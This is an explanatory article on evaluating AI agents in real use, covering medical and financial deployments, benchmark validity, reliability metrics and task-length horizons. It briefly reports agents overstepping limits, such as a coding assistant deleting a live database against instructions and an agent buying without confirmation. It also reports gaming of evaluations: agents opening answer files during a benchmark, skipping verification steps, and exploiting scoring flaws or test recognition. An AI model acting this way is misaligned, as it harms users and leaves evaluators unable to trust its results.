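# Evaluating AI agents in real use: medicine, finance and other working domains

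## What a benchmark score leaves out

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can act along the way, by calling software tools, sending messages or making transactions. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* contrasts agents, which carry results from step to step, with systems that produce their output in a single pass. The usual evidence of an agent's quality is its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, run outside the setting where the agent will work. Deployment evaluation, which judges the agent on real cases with real users in the setting where it works or will work, can give very different results.

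Agents differ in how much they may do without approval. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels for clinical systems. At A0 the system supplies information, and at A1 it gives advice. At A2 it prepares an action, such as an order in the hospital's computer, which a person must approve case by case. At A3 it carries out a bounded set of actions without that approval, and at A4 it manages care adaptively on its own. Each level applies to a particular task and action within a workflow, so one product could be at A1 for drug doses and at A3 for appointment reminders. The step from A2 to A3 matters a great deal for evaluation because, from A3 on, an error can reach the patient before anyone has checked it.

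### Scaffolds and trajectories

A language model cannot open a patient's record or book a flight by itself. It needs software, called a scaffold or harness, to connect it to its tools. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that any test of an agent tests the model and scaffold together. The scaffold can have a large effect on the score. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 94 tasks from the work of seven companies that use agents in their core business, and ran one model, Claude Opus 4.6, through several commercial scaffolds. It scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.45 in Codex. A hospital that connects a model to its records through its own software is therefore using a different agent from the one that received the published score.

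The trajectory is the full record of an agent's steps on a task: tool calls, intermediate results, messages. It is distinct from the final result. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end its trajectory with a message that the flight is booked, while the result is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A scoring rule that looks only at the message will pass an agent that booked nothing. Scoring can also err the other way. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the booking policy, which in Anthropic's view gave the user a better solution. (The airline might have taken another view.)

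### Construct validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence for a claim about the phenomenon. When construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

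A team of 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used constructed tasks at least in part. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and little more than half came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure. The sample ends in 2024, so it misses newer tests built from commercial work, such as AlphaEval.

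In the randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios that a person might face at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Given the full text, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 members of the UK public, randomly assigning each person to use one of the models or whatever source they would normally use. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group, who used their normal sources, had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The two groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action.

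The team tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with their users' results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. MedQA may be a fair test of medical knowledge, but it failed as a test of whether the public ends up well advised. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than the real participants, and their results only weakly predicted those of the participants.

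All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and they were used as chatbots that only gave advice, so the percentages will not carry over to current agents. There is less reason to think the mismatch between exam results and results in real use has gone away, since much of it came from the users.

A finance test might give an agent a company's annual report, ask for last year's operating margin and accept only the exact figure. A high score would be good evidence that the agent can find and compute numbers in company accounts, but poor evidence that it can advise a retired client on whether to buy the shares. That advice depends on the client's other holdings, tax position and need for cash, and on what the regulator lets an adviser recommend, none of which the test includes. Lu and colleagues describe existing finance benchmarks as curated by researchers, with the scope fixed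 in advance. Researchers can easily leave out factors like these when they set the scope, and the omission is hard to spot from the score.

### What changes between the test and the job

An exam question contains everything the candidate needs. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes how physicians instead gather facts in stages, through history-taking and tests, and have to judge when they know enough to act. Patients do not volunteer these facts in order. Bean, Payne and colleagues read 30 of their conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of what the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. In office work, according to Lu and colleagues, companies also give agents loosely worded requests, with the facts scattered over several documents and some constraints left unstated.

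A good answer helps only if the user acts on it. The models in the UK study mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice the rate at which users included one in their final answer. The models' suggestions were right 34.0% of the time and the users' final lists 38.7%, so users could barely tell good suggestions from bad. Clinical training does not remove this difficulty. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, found that clinicians working with a model did not always outperform the model alone.

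A general test can easily omit local rules. One conversation in the UK study included advice to call a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line. A bank's agent could make the same kind of mistake wherever the rules on what it may sell, and to whom, differ between countries.

A benchmark score also can't show how a tool will perform when conditions change after the test, as they did in the COVID-19 pandemic. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a prediction tool simpler than an agent, which alerts hospital staff to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case, the model's alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43% while the number of patients in those hospitals fell by 35%.

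Finally, a plain accuracy score counts all errors alike, though some do more harm than others. Rodriguez-Nava, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record*, tested agents that judged whether blood cultures, laboratory tests for infection in the blood, were appropriate. The agents had high sensitivity, meaning they caught most of the cases they were looking for, but low specificity, meaning they also flagged many cases they should have passed. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which neither number measures. A severity weight adds this information by stating how bad one kind of error is compared with another. Errors also become more harmful as the agent gains authority. Xu and colleagues point out that a transcription error in an ordinary dictation tool produces a flawed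 note, while the same error in an agent's workflow may set off a medication order before a clinician steps in.

### Process measures and end outcomes

A process measure shows how well the work was done, such as the quality of a clinical note or the time it took to write. The end outcome is the result the work is meant to produce, such as the patient's recovery or the client's financial gain. User satisfaction is neither, though studies often report it alongside them.

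*Large language models in real-world clinical workflows* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in which different measures gave different results. The system drafted replies to 75% of messages, and clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average. Time spent on the inbox did not change significantly, but clinicians reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. Satisfaction, on a scale from −100 to 100, ranged from 71 among primary care pharmacists to −60 among primary care nurses. A vendor could accurately quote the workload result and a sceptic the inbox time, but neither measures whether patients were better off.

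Process measures can also conflict. Wang and colleagues found that clinicians working with a language model produced better documentation, but with factual error rates of about 26% to 36%, and saved no time overall. A better process also doesn't guarantee a better end outcome. In another study that Artsi and colleagues reviewed, with 244 patients in group therapy, those who used an AI support tool dropped out less and recovered more often than those who used standard worksheets. But in a far larger randomised trial in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the system and 2.0% without it, which is no significant difference.

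### Study designs

Six study designs can produce evidence about an agent's work on real cases. The table lists them from weaker to stronger, up to the randomised trial. Monitoring comes last because it continues after release, but it does not replace a trial. A comparison arm is the set of cases handled without the agent, which shows what would have happened anyway.

| Design | Question it answers | What it cannot show |
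| --- | --- | --- |
| Review of past records | Does the agent reach the right answer on cases that are already closed? | How people would have reacted to its output, or what would have followed from a different decision |
| Silent testing: the agent runs on live cases, but its output affects nothing | Does it cope with current data in the form in which they arrive? | Whether it changes anyone's decisions, for better or worse |
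| Supervised pilot: people check its work on a limited number of cases | Can staff use it, and what goes wrong first? | Rare harms, or a benefit over usual practice if there is no comparison arm |
| Before-and-after comparison | Did results change when the agent arrived? | Whether the agent caused the change, since staff, patients or season may have changed too |
| Randomised trial: chance decides which cases or staff get the agent | Did the agent cause a difference? | Whether the result holds at other sites or for the next version, or how often very rare harms occur |
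| Continuing monitoring | Does it still work as models, users and conditions change? | What would have happened without it, unless some cases still go without |

Even the strongest study design provides evidence only about the outcome it measures. A randomised trial of note quality, for example, evaluates part of the process of care, not whether patients' health improves. An average over all cases can also hide poor reliability, which is a failure to behave consistently, robustly, predictably or safely.

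### The evidence for clinical agents in late 2026

Most of the evidence falls near the top of that table, or above it, in simulations with no real cases. Ardic (2026), a short narrative review from November, finds that the evidence on clinical agents is still largely technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation (following cases forward from the start of the study) in routine practice.

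Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, found 43 studies of agents, most of them in simulated or laboratory settings, with few clinical pilots or live deployments. The studies mainly reported efficiency and diagnostic accuracy, and rarely patients' outcomes or safety. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes two other reviews. One covered 20 studies of clinical agents and found no prospective multicentre trials, and the other found seven studies, one of which had used its agent with real patients. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* reports mostly retrospective prototypes and no prospective clinical endpoints.

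Xu and colleagues graded individual products on a scale from E0 to E3. E0 means no peer-reviewed evaluation, E1 means early observation or simulation, E2 means a prospective study of clinical impact without randomisation, and E3 means a randomised or similar study that demonstrates outcomes relevant to patients. Of the 29 agents in their table, 20 were graded E0, nine E1 and none higher. The grading may be generous, since three of the nine E1 grades rest at least partly on press or vendor material.

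Randomised evidence is scarce for language models in medicine generally. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies, of which 1,857 used simulated scenarios, 1,704 used exam-style tasks and 1,048 used real patient data. Of the studies using real patient data, 19 were prospective randomised trials, about 0.4% of all the studies identified. Some trials of agents exist. Njei and colleagues describe randomised work on an agent that drafts reports on electrical tests of nerves and muscles. Physicians rated the agent poorly for efficiency and ease of use and engaged with it little.

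Njei, Xu and Chen and their colleagues ended their literature searches between September and December 2025, so their counts miss most of what researchers published in 2026. Ardic's more recent review reaches a similar conclusion but gives no count. Silent testing is even harder to count because Njei and colleagues have no separate category for it. Artsi and colleagues found only four peer-reviewed studies of language models in live clinical workflows up to April 2025, and they list the lack of monitoring after release among the field's problems. Xu and colleagues describe a problem specific to agents, which may begin to skip verification steps while their answers still look right. They say that detecting this requires a baseline of the agent's behaviour over repeated runs, which most monitoring systems lack.

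## Measures of reliability that apply to any agent

To establish a baseline of an agent's behaviour over repeated runs, evaluators need measures of how those runs differ. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve such measures and applies them to 15 models. The measures can be used in different domains because they require only a record of repeated runs, a verdict on whether each run succeeded, the agent's own estimate of its success and a list of rules it must follow.

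The Princeton team starts from agents that looked capable in internal assessments but failed in use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without asking its user to confirm. A New York City government chatbot advised businesses to do illegal things. An average success rate gives little warning of such failures because it counts all errors alike and doesn't show whether an agent always fails on the same tasks or fails at random.

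### What the team took from safety engineering

Aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing have for decades measured reliability separately from average performance. US aviation rules require flight-critical software to respond the same way every time, and manufacturers test sensors in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor can fail and estimate how likely each is. Aviation also sets its strictest targets for the worst failures, allowing no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

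Rabanser and colleagues found the same four concerns in each industry and made them the dimensions of agent reliability. Consistency means that the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness means that it performs as well when conditions change in ways that should not matter, such as a reworded request. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, means that the agent seldom breaks its rules and causes limited damage when it does. The four dimensions do not cover deliberate attacks or whether an agent's goals are acceptable.

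In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Calculating it requires a definition of failure, a known pattern of use and known operating conditions, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that agents lack all three. For example, an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, or encounter web pages and requests that nobody listed in advance. They therefore offer their measures as a working substitute, noting that software engineers counted defects long before they had formal models of reliability.

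*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adopts the four dimensions and adds recoverability and governability. Its standard for reliability claims is stricter. They argue that a claim needs a stated definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence for the exact configuration in use. A new prompt or tool can invalidate the old evidence. These requirements are demanding for a general benchmark but more manageable for a single hospital or bank, which knows its own users, software and rules.

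### Consistency, pass@k and pass^k

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. The tester runs each of T tasks several times and records pₜ, the share of runs of task t that succeed. Then

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

The score is calculated by doubling each task's success rate, subtracting one, squaring the result, and averaging over the tasks. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0.

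An agent that solves one task in 5 of 5 runs and another in 3 of 5 has an accuracy of 80%. The first task scores (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1 and the second scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04, so the agent's outcome consistency is their average, 0.52. Another agent with 80% accuracy might solve four tasks every time and a fifth never, and would score 1. An agent that solved each task in 4 of 5 runs would score 0.36, the lowest value possible at that accuracy. An operator can keep the perfectly consistent agent away from the task it fails, but can't do this with the agent that scores 0.36, because it fails every task equally often.

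The formula replaces an earlier version that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so 4 successes in 5 scored the same as 3 in 5, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online table of results. Consistency figures from the first version of the study are therefore not comparable with the final ones. Even the corrected score is slightly too high when there are few runs. If every run were a coin toss, five runs per task would give an average score of 0.2 rather than 0, because five results can't split evenly and are often lopsided.

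An agent that fails consistently also scores well on consistency, so the score should be read alongside accuracy. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76 for a small model from 2024. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5% for a much stronger model, but an outcome consistency of only 0.83.

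The consistency dimension has two other parts, each with the same weight as outcome consistency. Trajectory consistency compares how often the agent takes each type of action across runs, and in what order. Princeton's *Methodology* restricts this comparison to successful runs, since failed ones may differ for unrelated reasons. Resource consistency compares costs, running times and numbers of calls. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) on one run and 50,000 on another run of the same request is hard to budget for, even if it succeeds both times.

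Benchmarks often summarise repeated runs with one of two other numbers. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries, and pass^k is the chance of success in all k. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

With a 90% success rate and eight tries, pass@8 is practically 100%, while pass^8 is about 43%. Which number matters depends on whether someone can pick out the good attempt. A programmer with a set of automatic tests can ask for eight versions of a program and keep one that passes. A bank whose agent handles the same request from eight customers needs all eight to go right, which makes pass^8 the relevant figure. Pan and colleagues likewise ask evaluators to report success in all k tries. (How success falls as a single task gets longer is a separate matter.)

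The 43% figure holds only if every task has the same 90% success rate. If the agent always solved nine tasks in ten and never solved the tenth, pass@8 and pass^8 would both be 90%. A gap between the two is therefore another sign of inconsistency, and Princeton reports a substantial one for every model.

### Robustness

To measure robustness, the tester runs the tasks under normal conditions, runs them again with something changed, and divides the second accuracy by the first:

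R = min(accuracy with the change / normal accuracy, 1)

The cap at 1 prevents an agent from earning extra credit if it does better after the change. An agent that falls from 80% to 68% when users reword their requests has a robustness of 0.85.

Rabanser and colleagues average three such ratios. The first covers reworded instructions, including hurried ones like those real users type, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" The second covers changes to the software around the agent, such as renamed data fields or a different date format. The third covers technical faults, such as timeouts and server errors.

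The ratio has the same weakness as consistency. An agent with low accuracy can still score well, because its accuracy has little room to fall. Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.98 for robustness on the airline tasks, slightly above GPT-5.5.

### Predictability

After each task, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. But a perfectly calibrated agent can give the same number for every task, which doesn't help users decide which ones to check. Discrimination measures whether the agent gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

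The Brier score rewards both. If cᵢ is the agent's confidence on task i, as a number from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then

P = 1 − (1/T) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result across the tasks. (The usual Brier score omits the subtraction, so lower is better.) It is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief.

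Two agents might each succeed on seven tasks out of ten. The first reports 70% confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and it scores 0.79. The second reports 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures. It is less well calibrated, because it always succeeds when it reports 95% and always fails when it reports 30%, but it scores 0.97. The second agent is far more useful to a supervisor who has time to check only three cases.

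Rabanser and colleagues rely on the agent's self-assessment because ordinary customers of the leading models can't see a model's internal probabilities. The agent gives this score only after it has finished, so the score can be used to send a case for review but not to stop a refund the agent has already paid.

### Safety, and why it stays out of the average

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks its rules with how serious the breaches are. Compliance is the share of tasks without any breach. For each task with a breach, the researchers take the worst one and give it a severity weight of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). The harm score is 1 minus the average of these weights. Then

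S = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a breach and its average severity. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 has a compliance of 0.936 and a harm score of 0.400, so its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or about 0.962.

Overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the worst harms are rare, and an average would hide them. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. They prefer to treat safety as a hard constraint, so that good scores elsewhere can't make up for a decline in safety. In *New Paper*, an essay on the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan add that they also left safety out for a more practical reason, because they are still working on how to measure it.

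Separate reporting only partly solves the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. The agent in their example would score 0.99. Anyone deciding whether to release an agent also needs the number of severe breaches and a description of each.

### The experiment

The 15 models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and date from early 2024 to May 2026. The researchers tested them on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA tests general-purpose assistants. The team used the 165 questions in its validation set, which require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. Only the exact answer counts as correct. τ-bench tests customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows an airline's policy and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. The team used 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because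 Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in a model's output, to zero for models that allowed it. They added five paraphrases of each task, which GPT-4o wrote. They also changed the data formats and injected a fault into 20% of tool calls. GPT-4o also judged whether agents broke rules and how serious the violations were.

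The table gives results for some of the models. They come from the tracker's pages on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, and from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 and *Provider* page for Google.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability | Safety (separate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
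| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
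| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

### What improved and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The first version of the study covered models up to January 2026. The team later added four newer models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7), which again improved clearly in accuracy and less in reliability. According to Princeton, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor on GAIA.

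The separate measures are more informative than the overall score, which is a poor guide to progress because its parts move for different reasons. On τ-bench, the overall score rose from 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5, and more than four fifths of that rise came from the Brier score. Robustness was already 0.98 and had almost no room to improve. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. If an agent always claimed 95% confidence, its Brier score would go from 0.28 to 0.82 as its accuracy went from 20% to 80%, even though its stated confidence would still not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

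Calibration has improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. On the airline tasks, it rose from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 to 0.89 for GPT-5.5. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse than older ones. These models estimate their overall success rate better than before but are no better at recognising which of their answers are wrong.

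Consistency has lagged, and agents that can solve a task often fail when they try it again. Smaller models are frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Agents also tend to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. On GAIA, their use of computing resources also varies widely.

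Most models handled technical faults and changed formats well, but they varied widely in how well they handled reworded requests. Rabanser and colleagues find it odd that agents handle a server failure better than a paraphrase. This may be partly because the fault test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before it returns an error. If the experiment ran that way, only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent.

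Compliance is much better in recent models. Claude 3 Haiku kept all the rules in 36% of airline tasks, and GPT-5.5 in 94%. In all models the most common breach was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues say that most breaches are of low to moderate severity, but GPT-5.5's harm score on the tracker is 0.400, which means that its breaches had an average weight of 0.6, worse than "medium".

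### How far the results can carry

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow base. With 26 airline tasks, each task is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy. The choice of tasks also affects the reliability scores. Almost every agent scored better on predictability and safety on the 26 verified tasks than on the full set of 50. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident. An organisation that builds its own test should therefore check the answers before it judges the agent's confidence.

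When the researchers audited their own software, they found that agents taking the GAIA benchmark could open a file containing the correct answers. They also found that, in many cases, agents had directly accessed a public copy of the benchmark online. The researchers blocked access to both for the final results.

The study used a single scaffold for each benchmark, so it can't separate the model's reliability from that of the software around it. Lu and colleagues found an 11-point gap between two scaffolds running the same model, which suggests that the scaffold could matter a good deal. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test Claude Code and Codex. They also warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at settings chosen for accuracy. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't offer that setting and ran with their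 defaults, which makes their consistency harder to compare with that of other models.

The safety scores are the least well supported. They depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models it graded, and the team lists human validation as future work. The researchers also chose the weights themselves. One severe breach counts as much as four minor ones, so an agent with minor breaches in 10% of its tasks gets the same score as one with severe breaches in 2.5%. A bank might accept the first agent and refuse the second, which is a reason to have domain experts set the weights. Converting GPT-4o's ratings into weights distorts the scores further. GPT-4o was instructed to treat 6 to 8 out of 10 as high severity, such as exposing personal data, but the formula treats those ratings as medium, with a weight of 0.5.

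Rabanser and colleagues concede that their choice of measures is partly subjective, but say they took the dimensions from established engineering fields and fixed the list of measures before running the experiments, so they could not pick the ones that showed slow progress. They also tell users to choose and weight the measures to suit the job, since consistency is a fault in a tool for brainstorming. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts many of these measures but never combines them into one score, and it sets a minimum result for each before testing begins. Keeping the scores separate seems better, given how much the Brier score contributes to the Princeton average.

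A more basic objection is that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always claims certainty. Rabanser and colleagues accept this at 100% accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks. Below 100%, they argue, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. At 80% accuracy, for example, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. This range shrinks as agents improve, and at 99% accuracy the score can't fall below 0.96.

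There is still no agreement on how accurate an agent must be before the pattern of its failures stops mattering. For agents that act on their own where the stakes are high, Rabanser and colleagues put the threshold between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. They expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the one from 90% to 99%, so they reject a straight-line projection of their own results, which would reach perfect reliability in about three years. Their data can't settle the question, since even the best agents in the study failed about one task in five.

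## General patterns in how agents fail

The Princeton measures describe an agent after someone has tested it, but an evaluator planning a test also needs some idea of where failures are likely. Research on agents in general suggests three starting predictions: agents succeed less often on longer tasks, may behave differently when they recognise a test, and exploit flaws in the rules that score them.

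### Task length and the time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, runs an agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. It measures difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work unattended. The professionals start with little knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

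Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of why success falls with length. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. If the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time that the task contains (a constant hazard), its success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

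where h is the 50% time horizon. Ord calls h the agent's half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The longest task on which the agent reaches a success rate p is t = h × log₂(1/p), where h, the agent's horizon, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is one hour, the agent reaches 80% success on tasks of up to about 19 minutes and 99% success on tasks of up to about 52 seconds. A firm that needed 99% success in customer service could therefore use this agent only for queries that take a person less than a minute to answer.

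Ord found that this formula fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, though he did not run a formal comparison. The formula overestimates success on shorter tasks and underestimates it on long ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The formula therefore implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but METR measured 15. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the formula implies about three times. The underestimate on long tasks was clearest for the human testers, who succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours. The formula predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%.

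The table compares a constant hazard with one that falls during the task, for an agent with a one-hour horizon. The second column of times comes from S(t) = 1/(1 + t/h), the type of curve METR fits, with a slope that roughly matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results.

| Success rate required | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, falling hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 36 seconds |
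| 90% | 9 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 25% | 2 hours | 3 hours |

The 99% figures in both columns are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Later analyses found the same departure in AI agents, and by 2026 Ord had concluded that their hazard probably falls during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve of success rate against task length can't establish this on its own. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of four hours and the other half 15 minutes, with a constant hazard in each. Average success is then 45% on one-hour tasks and 36% on two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard would give 20% (45% squared) on the two-hour tasks. The hazard seems to fall only because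 nearly all the longer tasks that succeed are of the easier kind. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote.

An agent's horizon is a poor guide to whether it will succeed at any single task, because results vary a great deal among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

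Zhao also tested whether the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. In four preregistered experiments with two open models, doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. The task was artificial, but the result suggests that extrapolating from short tasks could overestimate an agent's accuracy on long ones.

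The constant-hazard formula is still useful as a baseline. If an agent completes 95% of the cases that take a clerk ten minutes, the formula predicts that it will complete 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of hour-long cases. A much lower result would suggest that the steps get harder in longer cases. A higher result could mean that the agent recovers from its mistakes or that some cases are much easier than others. Running each case several times would help distinguish these two explanations.

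### Where time horizons stand in late 2026

By spring 2026, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

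The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

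A week-long horizon on software tasks is also little evidence that an agent can do an hour of work in another trade. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most of its tasks are self-contained and can be scored automatically. In its follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when METR scored their work as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which covers the November update, reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful.

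### Behaviour under test

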